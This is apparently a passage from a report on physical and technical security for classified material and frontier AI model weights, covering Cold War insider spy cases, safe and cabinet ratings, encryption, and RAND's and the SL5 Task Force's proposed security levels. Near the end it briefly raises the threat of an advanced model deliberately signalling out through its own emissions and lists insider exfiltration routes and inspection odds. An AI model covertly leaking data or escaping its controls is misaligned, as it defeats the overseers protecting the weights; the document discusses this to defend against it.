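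Baker and Hamilton were also wary of adding rules. They found the existing rules generally rigorous, and possibly so numerous that they were confusing. Some employees couldn't run programs they needed because the programs took longer than the time between bathroom breaks. A presidential advisory panel had already reviewed about 115 earlier reports on security at the Energy Department and its laboratories, and found the same critical flaws listed "over and over and over".

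### People who were allowed to open the safe

John Walker worked with the US Navy's cryptographic material, so he did not need an X-ray device to get past a safe's lock. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, writes that he betrayed the Navy's trust for 20 years. He was arrested in 1985, when the authorities arrested a record 11 Americans for espionage. However good its lock, a safe does not protect material from someone who is entitled to know the combination.

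The official history that covers Johnson has several similar cases:

| Spy | Position | Method | Payment | What exposed him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nelson Drummond, Navy, arrested 1962 | Received, filed and disposed of classified material at a unit in Rhode Island | Carried documents out; owned a miniature camera | About $10,000, suspected | The FBI learned that the Soviets had a particular document, and investigators traced it to his unit |
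| Raymond DeChamplain, Air Force, arrested 1971 | Ran a personnel office at a military advisory group in Bangkok | Carried documents out and used the office copier outside normal hours | $3,800 | Investigators were watching a KGB officer he met |
| William Kampiles, CIA, arrested 1978 | Junior employee for about eight months | Stole a Top Secret technical manual | $3,000 | He wrote to a CIA employee about meeting a Soviet official |

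No container, alarm or routine check revealed the theft in any of these cases. DeChamplain's colleagues might have noticed that the sergeant, who was often absent, had begun volunteering for extra work with Top Secret papers. The KGB worried that he was carrying out so many documents that he would be caught, and planned to train him to photograph them in the office instead, which would have left every original in its drawer.

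Clyde Conrad, an Army sergeant arrested in West Germany in 1988, was the custodian of classified documents in a division's war plans section. He sold NATO war plans to Hungarian intelligence for more than $1 million. Camp writes that he invited at least four Army colleagues to join an illegal money-making scheme, and none reported it. The American commander in Europe testified that the West would certainly have lost if the Soviets had used Conrad's information to launch an all-out war.

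Fischer's *Treason 101* describes a Defense Security Service database with more than 100 variables on 148 espionage cases from 1945 to 1998. *Espionage against the United States by American citizens, 1947-2001* (Herbig, Wiskoff and Riedel, 2002) analyses 150 cases, including the spies' means and methods. A later study by Herbig covers 209 people, but its five types of espionage include leaks, economic espionage and export violations, so the total isn't a count of thefts from classified storage.

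None of these datasets can show what share of all thefts were burglaries. They cover Americans, and Fischer's database includes only those arrested and convicted. It would omit a foreign team that opened a safe and left the country, or a clerk who was never caught. The datasets are useful for studying how known American spies worked, but the way they were compiled almost guarantees that nearly all the spies in them are insiders.

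### Rules aimed at insiders

The strictest control is two-person integrity, which applies to Top Secret cryptographic keys. Two authorised people must be present whenever anyone has access to the keys, and each must be able to recognise when the other breaks the rules. The container has two locks, and no one person may know both combinations. The control is this strict because anyone who copies a key may be able to read all the messages it protects.

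Johnson got past both locks at Orly while nobody was watching, so two locks alone weren't enough. If a second person had been in the building, Johnson could not have driven off with the pouches unless that person was asleep or also working for the KGB.

A rule that requires only two signatures is much weaker than one that requires two combinations held by different people. The Air Force required a witness when staff destroyed Top Secret documents, and DeChamplain forged the witness's signature. A second person's combination is harder to fake than a signature, although careless holders can tell each other their numbers.

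Collusion is the remaining weakness. If one employee in 1,000 is disloyal and managers pair people at random, about one pair in a million will have two disloyal members. The real chance must be higher, because spies recruit their friends. Walker ran a ring, and Conrad recruited other soldiers.

Two-person rules also take a lot of staff time. Shortly before the 1994 review, the Director of Central Intelligence dropped a broader rule that had required two people in areas holding sensitive intelligence material. The commission counted the manpower saved as progress. Some military programmes with specially restricted access kept the rule.

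A memorandum from the Department of the Air Force (2025) requires random entry and exit inspections at least quarterly at vaults and open storage areas that hold significant amounts of classified material. Inspectors check people entering for forbidden devices and people leaving for unauthorised documents. The local commander decides which rooms qualify and sets a schedule, for example three hours of checking every fifth person's pockets, wrists and bags. The memorandum renewed one from August 2024 and was due to expire in August 2026 unless the Air Force made it permanent.

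At the minimum rate, the inspections are a weak defence against a single theft. If inspectors check one person in five on one of the about 65 working days in a quarter, and are at the door when the thief leaves, they have a 1 in 325 chance of checking someone who steals once. Someone who carries papers out every working day for a year faces four inspections and has a 59 percent chance of being checked (1 − 0.8⁴). The rule is therefore better suited to catching a repeat thief like DeChamplain than a one-time thief like Kampiles. The Air Force recommends only visual checks, which could easily miss a memory card. A thief who sees the inspectors can also go back and return the papers to the safe.

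Random checks don't replace an inventory, because an inventory can reveal that a document is missing even if nobody saw it leave. It won't reveal that someone copied a document. In 2022 the Air Force let commanders decide whether to conduct the full annual inventory of Top Secret documents.

### Does the empty record show deterrence?

Strict storage may be the reason that nearly all the known thieves are insiders. If foreign services think a vault is too hard to enter, they won't try, and the record will show thefts by insiders but no break-ins. Jushkin's account of Orly fits this explanation well: KGB officers looked at the building, gave up on a covert entry and needed about three years to get an agent in place and begin stealing. The KGB still got the secrets, but the barrier delayed the theft and made it depend on a man whose wife and accomplice could expose him.

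The record would look the same if the barriers hardly mattered. In 1993 about 3.2 million people held American security clearances. A foreign intelligence service needs only one of them to be willing, and several of those who were willing were paid less than $5,000. A service that has someone to bring out the contents has little reason to risk an arrest on foreign soil by burgling even a flimsy cabinet.

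During the Cold War, agencies often granted waivers that let domestic offices keep classified papers in cabinets without GSA approval, secured by a bar and a combination lock. The commission found no evidence that the waivers had compromised security, although these offices should have attracted burglars if strong containers were what deterred them. But agencies often granted the waivers because other layers of security were in place, so guards and controlled buildings may have deterred burglars instead. A skilled intruder could also have opened one of these cabinets without anybody noticing, so this evidence, like the rest of the record, could miss undetected thefts.

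Better evidence would have to come from foreign intelligence services' own records of the targets they considered and rejected. Published results of penetration tests would also help by showing whether a burglary could succeed, but they would not show whether anyone had been planning one.

Without waiting for such evidence, the commission concluded that physical security inside the United States was often excessive and not based on the actual threat. It proposed two standard levels of protection for all classified material and opposed replacing locks already in approved use. One contractor expected replacing its locks to cost more than $7.3 million. The government mostly did not follow these proposals. In 1999, Joint Security Commission II tracked the recommendations and recorded that President Clinton's 1995 order on classification had not included the two levels. The Defense Department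 kept replacing locks in order of priority.

That caution is defensible. If the barriers do deter burglars, removing them would lead to burglaries that might leave no trace, and the government might never learn of its mistake. But the same reasoning can justify almost any precaution. The commission described a programme manager who required a separate alarm on each drawer of a five-drawer safe, in a room that already had an alarm.

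## Classified data on computers

Unlike paper, a server that runs overnight needs power, cooling and a network connection wherever it is stored. Federal rules let an agency keep a running server in an approved room or in a special Class 5 cabinet. If staff can switch the server off, they can remove its drives and lock those up instead.

### Two sets of rules for one machine

The general storage rule protects classified information "regardless of its form", so it applies to hard drives as well as letters. Section 2001.50, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart E—Safeguarding*, also requires each agency head to protect classified data on computers and networks under the policies of the Committee on National Security Systems and under Intelligence Community Directive 503. The committee is an interagency body that sets security policy for classified government systems, and the directive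 covers risk management and approval for intelligence systems.

The physical rules are meant to stop someone from breaking in and taking the drive. They do little against someone who logs in from another building, because a remote login doesn't set off a motion sensor. A classified server therefore needs both a suitable room or container and a separate approval for the computer, and neither can replace the other.

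An agency must protect a computer's password at the highest classification level the computer may process. If an administrator writes down the password to a Top Secret server, the slip of paper needs the same storage as a Top Secret document.

The regulation's rules on copying are harder to apply to computers than to photocopiers. Staff must keep reproduction to the minimum that operations require, and every copy needs the same protection as the original. But a computer copies data whenever it makes a backup or loads a file into memory. An AI company that serves many users also puts a copy of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, on every group of machines that runs it, and each group would need the full protection.

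When an agency destroys classified information, including data on worn-out drives, it must destroy it completely. If the National Security Agency (NSA) has a list of evaluated equipment for the destruction method, the agency must use equipment from that list. A data centre that normally returns failed drives to the manufacturer for a refund would probably have to stop doing so.

### Locking up the drives

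The simplest arrangement is to remove the drives and store them in any approved container, including a Class 6 filing cabinet. Under the Defense Department's June 2026 checklist, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Storage/Handling of Classified Documents, Media, Equipment* (2026), a classified drive that is neither in approved storage nor under someone's control is a Category I finding. The checklist's example is an employee who goes to lunch and leaves the drive in the machine without asking a cleared colleague to take charge of it. Even if cleared colleagues are nearby, one of them has to know that the drive is there and that they are responsible for it.

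This works well for idle model weights. At one byte per parameter (one learned number), a model with a trillion parameters takes up one terabyte. The American chip company NVIDIA says its DGX B300 server, which has eight AI processors (GPUs), includes eight cache drives of 3.84 terabytes each. Each drive could hold three copies of the model. The drives would fit in a corner of a filing-cabinet drawer, but small drives are also easy to lose, as the Los Alamos case showed.

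It works badly for weights in use because the server has to shut down every night. Staff would also have to remove every drive that might hold classified data and make sure that nothing else in the machine retains any. The DGX B300 has ten drives, including two boot drives. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 is a complete rack with 72 GPUs. The version described in GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* has 90 drive bays, five in each of its 18 compute trays.

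The alternative is to leave everything running in an open storage room. The equipment can be any size, and the agency can add racks without buying a container for each. But the drives in many servers slide out at the front, so an intruder who gets into the room may need very little time to take one. The agency therefore depends on the walls, the alarm and the people who respond to it.

### The Class 5 computer cabinet

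The information processing system (IPS) cabinet is a safe, modified from a Class 5 container, for running classified computers, servers and encryption equipment with the door closed and nobody present, according to the DoD Lock Program's *Information Processing System (IPS) Containers*. It has mounting rails, a power supply, a cooling system and a protected exit for cables. It also has the usual Class 5 ratings and an FF-L-2740 lock.

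A server that holds Secret material in an approved cabinet needs none of the supplemental controls that an open storage room does, so a military unit with a single classified server in an ordinary building can avoid converting a room to open storage.

Such a cabinet is hard to design because a computer needs holes in the steel for cables and cooling. GSA's *Cabinet, Security, Information Processing System Storage, Class 5* (2004, since revised) requires these openings to give the same protection as the rest of the cabinet. A separate opening for power lines must be no more than an inch across. Manufacturers may add threaded holes for attaching a junction box over the cable entry, but the holes must not go all the way through, and steel plates must back them so that an intruder can't use them as a starting point for breaking in.

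That specification requires the label to say that the cabinet is "Not for the storage of hard copy materials". Yet *GSA Approved Security Containers*, a January 2026 brochure from the approved manufacturer Will-Burt, advertises the company's cabinet for classified documents as well as computer equipment. An owner should follow the label rather than the brochure.

GSA lists four standard sizes. Equipment height is in rack units (U) of 1¾ inches each.

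| Size | Rack width | Equipment height | Largest outside dimensions (height × width × depth) | Approximate shipping weight | Minimum airflow per fan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 19 in | 13U | 34 × 26 × 46 in | 1,080 lb | 105 cubic ft a minute |
| II | 19 in | 26U | 56 × 26 × 46 in | 1,590 lb | 230 cubic ft a minute |
| III | 23 in | 13U | 34 × 32 × 46 in | 1,200 lb | 230 cubic ft a minute |
| IV | 23 in | 26U | 56 × 32 × 46 in | 1,680 lb | 400 cubic ft a minute |

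Some cabinets on sale exceed these limits. NAVFAC's *Class 5 IPS Containers*, which lists exact dimensions by manufacturer, gives a width of 29¾ inches for the Size I and II cabinets from Trusted Systems, nearly four inches over GSA's stated maximum. The manufacturer's figure is therefore the better one for checking whether a cabinet will fit through a doorway.

### Would an AI server fit?

The table below compares the largest standard cabinet with two pieces of NVIDIA equipment. The rack's dimensions come from GIGABYTE, and its heat figure comes from Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, which describes a cooling system sized for 227 kilowatts per rack.

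| | Size IV cabinet | One DGX B300 server | One Vera Rubin NVL72 rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 56 in outside, 45½ in of rack space | 17.4 in | 90.6 in |
| Width | 32 in outside | 19 in | 23.6 in |
| Depth | 46 in outside | 35.7 in | 47.2 in |
| Heat to remove | Depends on the cooling the buyer orders | 14.5 kW | Up to 227 kW |
| Cooling method | Air | Air | Liquid |

The rack is out of the question. It is almost three feet taller than the outside of the cabinet and slightly deeper.

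The single server would probably fit in the cabinets on NAVFAC's list, but the depth is tight. The cabinets are between 41 and 44 inches deep on the outside, and the cables need some of that space. The server weighs 370 pounds and takes up 10U, which is short enough for even the smallest cabinet.

Heat is the larger problem. Will-Burt's cabinet has a heat exchanger that cools the equipment without letting in outside air. The exchanger removes 5,100 British thermal units (BTU) an hour, or about 1.5 kilowatts. The server produces up to 49,476 BTU an hour, nearly ten times as much.

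A cabinet that blows room air through the equipment can do better. For air at ordinary pressure, engineers use this approximation:

heat removed (BTU an hour) ≈ 1.08 × airflow (cubic feet a minute) × temperature rise (°F)

If the air warms by 30°F as it passes through the cabinet, a fan that moves 400 cubic feet a minute removes about 13,000 BTU an hour. The server would need four of these fans, or seven of the 230-cubic-foot fans required as a minimum for a Size II cabinet. GSA leaves the type and amount of cooling to the buyer, so a buyer could order that many. But each added vent must resist entry as well as the surrounding steel does, and the room's cooling system must then remove the heat.

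An agency could perhaps keep one DGX B300 in an approved container with specially designed cooling. The server's GPUs have 2.3 terabytes of memory in total, enough to hold a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter, with memory left over to run it. One server might therefore be enough for an office that needed a single running copy for a small number of users.

Newer hardware makes this harder. NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* describes a rack of eight next-generation DGX Rubin NVL8 servers that draws about 225 kilowatts. Each server draws about 28 kilowatts, nearly twice as much as a DGX B300. NVIDIA offers the Rubin server only with liquid cooling. The 2004 cabinet specification lists vents, fans, blowers and self-contained air conditioning as the permitted cooling equipment. It doesn't mention pipes that carry coolant in from outside, which would need their own protected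 openings.

Agencies can buy custom cabinets in sizes other than the four standard ones. ISOO allows them to buy a cabinet that has no government stock number directly from an approved manufacturer, and GSA's April 2026 list includes five manufacturers of these cabinets. Under the 2004 specification, though, GSA must test each new set of dimensions, and a single-door cabinet must measure 30 inches or less in at least one direction.

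The 2004 specification also limits the cabinet's own weight to 250 pounds per square foot of base, and a cabinet tall enough for a full rack could exceed that. The heaviest cabinet on NAVFAC's list weighs 1,680 pounds and has about 10,100 square inches of outer surface, or roughly a sixth of a pound per square inch. At the same average weight per square inch, a cabinet 95 inches high, 30 wide and 54 deep would weigh about 3,200 pounds on a base of 11¼ square feet, which is 284 pounds per square foot. This is a rough estimate, because the listed weight may include packing and fittings. A wider base would lower the figure, but even if the cabinet met the weight limit, the manufacturer would have to remove 227 kilowatts of heat, about 150 times what Will-Burt's exchanger can handle.

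There would be little point in trying to fit a single rack into an approved container, because frontier AI companies use many racks together. Supermicro's basic building block for these systems has 1,152 GPUs in 16 racks and draws up to five megawatts. Hardware on this scale has to go in a vault, a SCIF or an open storage area. The container ratings in man-minutes therefore don't apply to the running machines, although they still apply to any safe that holds spare drives or keys.

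### Encryption in place of steel

Encryption makes data unreadable to anyone without the key, including someone who steals the drive it is stored on. Government agencies already rely on encryption when they send classified data, even Top Secret, over approved electronic systems.

Agencies can also protect a drive holding classified data with two independent layers of commercial encryption, under an NSA programme called Commercial Solutions for Classified. When the device is off and locked, staff may be able to handle it as unclassified equipment if they meet the approving official's conditions. They should still keep track of it, because someone who got hold of it unnoticed could tamper with it to capture the password when the owner next types it in.

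Encryption must be approved for the purpose before an agency can rely on it to leave a classified drive outside a safe. The DGX B300's cache drives encrypt themselves, and its two start-up drives can be encrypted with software, but these ordinary commercial features aren't enough on their own.

Encryption moves the need for strong storage from the drive to the key. It adds almost nothing if the key is left next to the drive, but if the key is in an approved container in another building, a thief has to defeat that container as well. Keys are commonly 256 bits (32 bytes) long, so a key is much easier to put in a safe than a data centre is, and its small size also suits controls such as two-person integrity.

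Encryption is far harder to defeat by guessing than an approved lock. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, compared with the million combinations required of the lock, and finding the right key at a billion billion guesses a second would take about 10⁵¹ years on average. But a flaw in an encryption method exposes every drive that relies on it, including drives stolen years earlier, whereas breaking into a safe exposes only what is inside it. Guards can also interrupt a burglar at a safe, but not somebody working on a stolen copy at home. An agency that depends on encryption instead of a safe should therefore be able to replace the method quickly if somebody finds a flaw, although the new method won't protect copies that have already been stolen.

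### While the machine is running

Drive encryption does not protect data that the computer has already decrypted. To run a model, a server reads the encrypted weights from its drives, decrypts them and loads them into the GPUs' memory. The machine usually also holds the key or something derived from it. An intruder who reaches the running server, in person or over the network, may therefore be able to get the weights without breaking the encryption. A server that runs around the clock is always exposed in this way, so it needs an approved room or cabinet however good its drive encryption is.

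Cutting the power restores most of the protection, but only if the machine can't unlock itself when the power returns. Data centre operators prefer servers that restart without help after a power cut. If the key is stored inside the server to allow this, someone who steals the server may get the key too. Having a person enter the key at each restart is safer but slower. A separate key server in a well-protected room is a compromise, because a stolen machine could no longer reach it.

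Chip companies are trying to protect data while chips are working on it through "confidential computing", which uses hardware to isolate the data. According to Data Center Frontier's *NVIDIA’s Rubin Redefines the AI Factory*, NVIDIA presents the Vera Rubin NVL72 as the first platform to offer this across a whole rack. It could stop a dishonest administrator or a compromised operating system from reading the weights out of memory. It does less to justify relaxing the physical security rules, because the chips still have to work with the unencrypted weights, and an attacker who can take the hardware apart has options that a remote one doesn't.

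### Cables and emissions

Classified data also has to leave the cabinet or room at some point, and the regulation forbids sending it over unsecured voice or data circuits. That leaves two practical choices. The agency can encrypt the data before it reaches the outside cable, which is why an IPS cabinet may hold encryption equipment along with the server. Or it can send the data unencrypted through a protected distribution system, typically a cable inside a metal pipe with sealed joints that staff inspect for tampering, or one with an alarm. Encryption is usually more practical over long distances, because staff must be able to inspect the whole length of the pipe.

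Computers also give off faint radio and electrical signals, and with the right equipment an eavesdropper can sometimes reconstruct data from them. TEMPEST is the government's name for the study and control of these emissions. Section 2001.51 of the regulation lets each agency head decide whether the risk justifies shielding, so the decision could reasonably differ between a remote military base and an office that shares a wall with a foreign company.

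A cabinet can combine shielding with physical protection. Trusted Systems' *Tempest Information Processing Security Container* describes an enclosure inside a Class 5 safe, which lets the owner use ordinary commercial computers instead of expensive shielded ones. Its cooling system removes up to 4,000 BTU an hour (about 1.2 kilowatts), even less than Will-Burt's exchanger can remove. An agency that needed shielding for racks of AI hardware would presumably shield the room instead.

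### Frontier models already on classified systems

Some frontier models already run under these rules. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, with help from Microsoft. Researchers from the three American nuclear weapons laboratories were to share it, and Los Alamos planned to move the machine to a classified network. The weights went to the laboratory that year. OpenAI had to provide a copy because a computer cut off from the internet can't send questions to OpenAI's servers the way ordinary customers do.

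Companies had put AI models on classified systems before Venado. In May 2024 Microsoft told Bloomberg that it had put OpenAI's GPT-4 in a cloud for American intelligence agencies, isolated from the internet. In November 2024 Anthropic and the data-analysis company Palantir announced that Anthropic's Claude models would be available in a Palantir system approved for data up to Secret. Anthropic introduced its Claude Gov models in June 2025 and said agencies at the highest level of national security were already using them. In February 2026 OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Defense Department's classified network.

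The companies' announcements name the customers, and in some cases the computer or the classification level, but they don't describe the rooms, alarms or response times, or identify who holds the encryption keys. Venado has more than 2,500 GPUs and uses liquid cooling, so it's fairly safe to guess that the laboratory doesn't keep it in approved cabinets and relies instead on the room and the layers of security around it. The cloud systems are harder to judge, because a single copy of a model might run on anything from one server to many racks.

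These cases show that agencies can run frontier models under the classified rules. They are weaker evidence that anyone has judged the rules strong enough to protect the weights. The computers need this protection because users put classified data into them, and a commercial model installed there gets the same protection whether or not its weights are secret. If an agency trains the model further on classified material, the weights may reveal some of that material, and then they need the protection even without other classified data on the computer.

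The developer also keeps its own copies in ordinary data centres, so a thief who wants the commercial version of a model can try those instead of Los Alamos.

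## What AI security proposals take from the classified rules

AI developers keep weights in commercial data centres, where the classified storage rules don't normally apply. Since 2024 several groups have proposed security requirements for these buildings. The SL5 Standard borrows the most from the classified rules, because it would put the machines in rooms built like SCIFs.

### RAND's five levels

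In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND defined five security levels by the attacker each should stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 professional hackers making opportunistic attempts, and SL3 criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state-backed groups. SL5 should plausibly stop most of the handful of operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities. RAND drew on interviews with about 30 experts and offered the levels as benchmarks, not as a compliance standard. It judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5.

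Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. At SL3, every route from a public space to the servers must pass through at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints. Staff search the premises for intruders and unauthorised devices, for example every hour and every month respectively. At SL4, guards and electronic systems cover every route, so that neither one person nor two together can reach the machines without further approval. Nobody may bring a phone, laptop or memory stick near the machines. At SL5, several armed guards are on duty at all times, nobody may work on the system alone, and staff inspect the equipment about once a week for drill holes, swapped cables and hidden devices.

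An hourly search has a one in two chance of interrupting a 30-minute covert entry, compared with one in four for the federal check on a Top Secret container, which happens every two hours.

For SL5, RAND calls for protection equivalent to what the government requires for its most restricted intelligence material, and refers readers to the SCIF specification for some of the details. The five- and 15-minute response limits therefore apply by reference, and RAND sets no response time of its own. It doesn't ask for government accreditation.

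The closest equivalent to a rated barrier is an enclosure around a special-purpose computer that stores the weights and can only run or fine-tune the model. RAND calls for this enclosure to meet "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, the federal standard for cryptographic hardware. The standard has only four levels, so no product can meet the requirement as written. RAND also says that compliance might not be enough and recommends asking the national security agencies.

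The experts disagreed most about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The SL5 list is therefore informed judgment and isn't based on a working SL5 site.

### A SCIF that the company approves

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turn RAND's top security level into requirements for buildings, equipment and staff. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, an Institute for Security and Technology project that brings together AI companies, data centre operators and former officials. They assume an attacker with about 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

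Version 0.1, dated March 2026, covers only the measures that take years to prepare. It is meant to let a company switch to SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The requirements are an overlay, a set of additions to the catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

All the machines and workstations on the protected network must be in "Red Zones", rooms built to the SCIF rules. The standard makes three substitutions:

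- information that the company designates as needing SL5 protection takes the place of classified information;
- the company's chief security officer or site security manager takes the place of the government's accrediting official;
- the company's own top clearance, called SenL-5, takes the place of a government clearance.

The second substitution removes a separation of duties. At a government SCIF, the site security manager advises and the accrediting official decides. Under the SL5 Standard, the same manager may do both, and the company would also judge for itself whether a fence or a lobby guard provides security in depth. The draft includes no counterpart to the separate official who grants waivers. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this kind of self-certification gives meaningful assurance.

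In place of government clearances, employees fill in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the government's background questionnaire, and the company checks it against whatever private sources it may lawfully use. People at the two highest of the five levels are also interviewed, as are their referees, and the company screens SenL-5 staff again every 13 months. But a company can't search intelligence files for an applicant's foreign contacts, and Thiergart and colleagues accept that private vetting is inherently limited. They suggest that companies may need government help, through classified contracts, shared information or a new law. Since nearly all the known thieves of classified material had authorised access, this may be the weakest of the three substitutions.

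The draft adopts only an "applicable subset" of the SCIF rules. A company worried only about theft of weights and keys needs fewer rules than one that also fears sabotage, the actions of its own AI systems or theft of research ideas. The draft doesn't list which rules apply in each case.

That matters for soundproofing. Research ideas can leak through conversations and visible screens, as RAND points out in a later report on algorithmic insights, so a room where researchers talk needs SCIF-grade acoustic walls, but a room that contains only servers doesn't. The draft nevertheless lists sound-rated walls among the general construction requirements.

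### Five minutes or fifteen

Thiergart and colleagues summarise the SCIF alarm rules in one sentence, with a five-minute response for open storage and 15 minutes for closed storage. The federal rules have a third case:

| Storage in the United States | SL5 Standard | Federal rules for SCIFs |
|---|---|---|
| Closed storage | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Open storage without security in depth | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
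| Open storage with security in depth | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |

The last row is the relevant one for an AI data centre, because racks of running servers don't fit in approved containers and so count as open storage. The SL5 Standard also requires every facility to have security in depth. A company that follows the draft's exact wording needs guards who can arrive within five minutes, while a federal agency with the same building could allow 15.

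The draft may be deliberately stricter, but an omission seems more likely. Thiergart and colleagues point out where they depart from the SCIF rules on cables, but here they cite the federal documents as their source and give no reason for a change. The June 2026 revision, in the SL5 Task Force's *ICD 705 Facility Requirements*, has the same wording. Whether the stricter rule is intended affects how much a data centre costs to guard and where a company can build it.

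The draft also cites the March 2020 edition of the SCIF specification instead of the later version 1.5.1. This probably makes little difference, because the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's covering memorandum for version 1.5.1 concerns a chapter on rooms for allied personnel.

### Weight enclaves and the outbound limit

The SL5 network has no connection to the internet. Inside it, the most sensitive machines form "Weight Enclaves", smaller isolated networks for any work that needs direct access to the weights, such as training and running the model. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run there, and researchers can't type in code and try it out. Experiments that the AI itself designs run elsewhere on the SL5 network, in confined environments.

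Each enclave must be in a single building. Two enclaves cannot have a direct network connection, so large transfers between them have to travel on encrypted drives. This could rule out training one model across several sites, which normally requires a constant exchange of updates. Thiergart and colleagues mention carrying the updates between sites once a day as a speculative alternative.

Those drives could hold a complete copy of a model, yet the draft calls only for "appropriate physical safeguards". It doesn't require an approved container at either end of the trip or specify who may carry the drives. The federal rules are much more specific about moving Top Secret papers.

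Hardware also caps how fast data can leave an enclave. If every other defence fails and the attack goes unnoticed, the weights still leak out slowly. Let E be the amount of data worth stealing and B the cap. The theft then takes at least:

t = E ÷ B

The draft sets no figure for B and leaves companies to choose one based on the model's size and the threat. The June revision of the control, in the SL5 Task Force's *Prevent Exfiltration*, still sets no figure.

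RAND's 2024 security levels include numerical limits on how much data can leave a network. At SL4, the limit for all network connections combined might be 5 percent of the weights' size per year, though RAND says this threshold needs more research. At SL5, no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave a completely isolated network by any route, including drives and paper.

RAND also warns against using the full size of the model in such calculations. A copy that stores each weight in only four bits can still work well, and part of a model may be enough to be dangerous. It recommends assuming that the effective size is a tenth of the actual size or less. For a model of one terabyte, the minimum times are:

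| Cap | Whole model | Four-bit copy, half the size | A tenth of the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent a year (50 GB) | 20 years | 10 years | 2 years |
| 50 GB a month | 20 months | 10 months | 2 months |

For a model of this size, the SL5 limit is 12 times looser than the SL4 limit, and it is stricter only for models larger than 12 terabytes. An SL5 site must also meet the SL4 requirements, so the 5 percent cap would still apply to its network connections, and the monthly limit would matter mostly for data that people carry out.

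A tight cap also restricts legitimate work. Fifty gigabytes a year is about 1.6 kilobytes a second. At roughly four bytes per token (a word or part of a word), that is about 400 tokens a second, shared among everyone who uses the model from outside the enclave. A company running thousands of AI agents would exceed this almost immediately if all their output had to leave the enclave.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest doing more of the processing inside, removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or sending out only a high-level plan for weaker models to follow. They note that the method depends on the weights being much larger than the useful output. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such caps. Some thought them incredibly useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm it.

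Like a safe's man-minute rating, the cap on outgoing data sets a minimum delay for a thief. The cap's delay is far longer, but it applies only to data sent over the network. Someone could still walk out with a drive, so the enclave also needs a secure room.

### Two people in the room

Federal rules require two-person integrity for Top Secret cryptographic keys. The SL5 Standard extends this requirement to every Red Zone, where two authorised people must be present at all times. A SenL-5 employee must escort anyone who isn't SenL-5 staff, including repair technicians, throughout their visit. Every entrance has a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors that prevents anyone from following an authorised person inside.

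In the draft, "at all times" could mean around the clock or whenever someone is inside. Around-the-clock presence would need far more staff and would make the zone a continuous-operation room, which has different SCIF rules.

A larger difficulty is the number of people who would need the top clearance, SenL-5. It is meant for the few custodians of the weights, but Red Zones also include any office from which staff use the SL5 network, such as one in San Francisco. A researcher there would need either SenL-5 or a constant escort. If a company cleared hundreds of researchers, the category would lose much of its purpose, and some of RAND's experts thought weights could be secure only if access fell to the low tens of people. The Task Force could solve this by setting different entry rules for offices and weight enclaves.

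Two people must also approve critical operations on the weights, such as using the keys that protect them, and at least one approver must be a SenL-5 custodian. The draft recommends enforcing this technically, for example by giving each person only part of the secret, so that a forged signature isn't enough.

### Decryption inside the chip

Ordinary drive encryption stops protecting the weights once a server loads them into memory. The SL5 Standard deals with this by treating the AI processor, or accelerator, as a separate secure device inside a computer that may already be under an attacker's control. It works in this order:

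1. The weights arrive at the accelerator in encrypted form.
2. The accelerator blocks the rest of the computer from reading the relevant memory.
3. It decrypts the weights and does the calculation.
4. It encrypts anything that has to leave, and only then lets the computer read that memory again.

Accelerators that work together must also encrypt the traffic between them. They run only signed code, but an attacker who controls the computer might still combine many small permitted operations into a sequence that leaks the weights. Each accelerator therefore has to check the order of operations as well, or run only larger blocks of code that somebody has verified as safe in any combination.

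Current products don't meet these requirements. Thiergart and colleagues say that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the computer's main processor to isolate memory and verify code, and that commercial chips aren't built to resist physical attacks. A chipmaker has to include such features before it finalises the design, so AI companies need to ask for them years in advance. Another open question in the draft is whether suitable chips will be available in time.

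The chips must also resist tampering wherever they hold unencrypted data, and may respond to an attack by erasing that data. This is the draft's closest equivalent to a safe for weights in use. But the draft doesn't specify how long the protection must hold or which tools testers should use, so a buyer couldn't compare two chips the way GSA labels let them compare two cabinets.

### Cables, shielding and other open questions

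Federal rules let an agency protect data leaving a secure room with either encryption or a protected cable system. The draft SL5 Standard requires both for traffic from a weight enclave. This is workable between neighbouring buildings, and the draft's overview describes the protected cables as being for "nearby connections", but the detailed control doesn't include that limit. On a strict reading, a company whose researchers use a model from another city might need hundreds of miles of protected cable.

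Racks that process the weights must have shielding that weakens radio signals by 100 decibels, which means cutting their power ten billion times. Thiergart and colleagues want this to stop eavesdroppers, and also to stop an advanced model from deliberately signalling through its own emissions. But an appendix asks whether a lower figure would be enough. It leaves other physical questions open too:

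- whether a weight enclave needs a separate rack, room or building;
- how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression that several Red Zones share;
- which TEMPEST category a Red Zone belongs to, and therefore how much protection against emissions it needs.

The choice between a separate rack, room or building for the machines that hold the weights has the largest effect on physical security. With only a separate rack, everyone admitted to the Red Zone could walk up to those machines. A separate room would add another wall, door and alarm. Builders need an answer early, but the June revision still lists this question among the SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions*.

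### Three other documents from 2026

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities for running finished models. The facilities would divide their systems into strictly separated parts and use data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. Engineers would prove mathematically that critical components behave as intended. RAND now says companies could build such facilities with proven technology, though it judged SL5 out of reach two years earlier.

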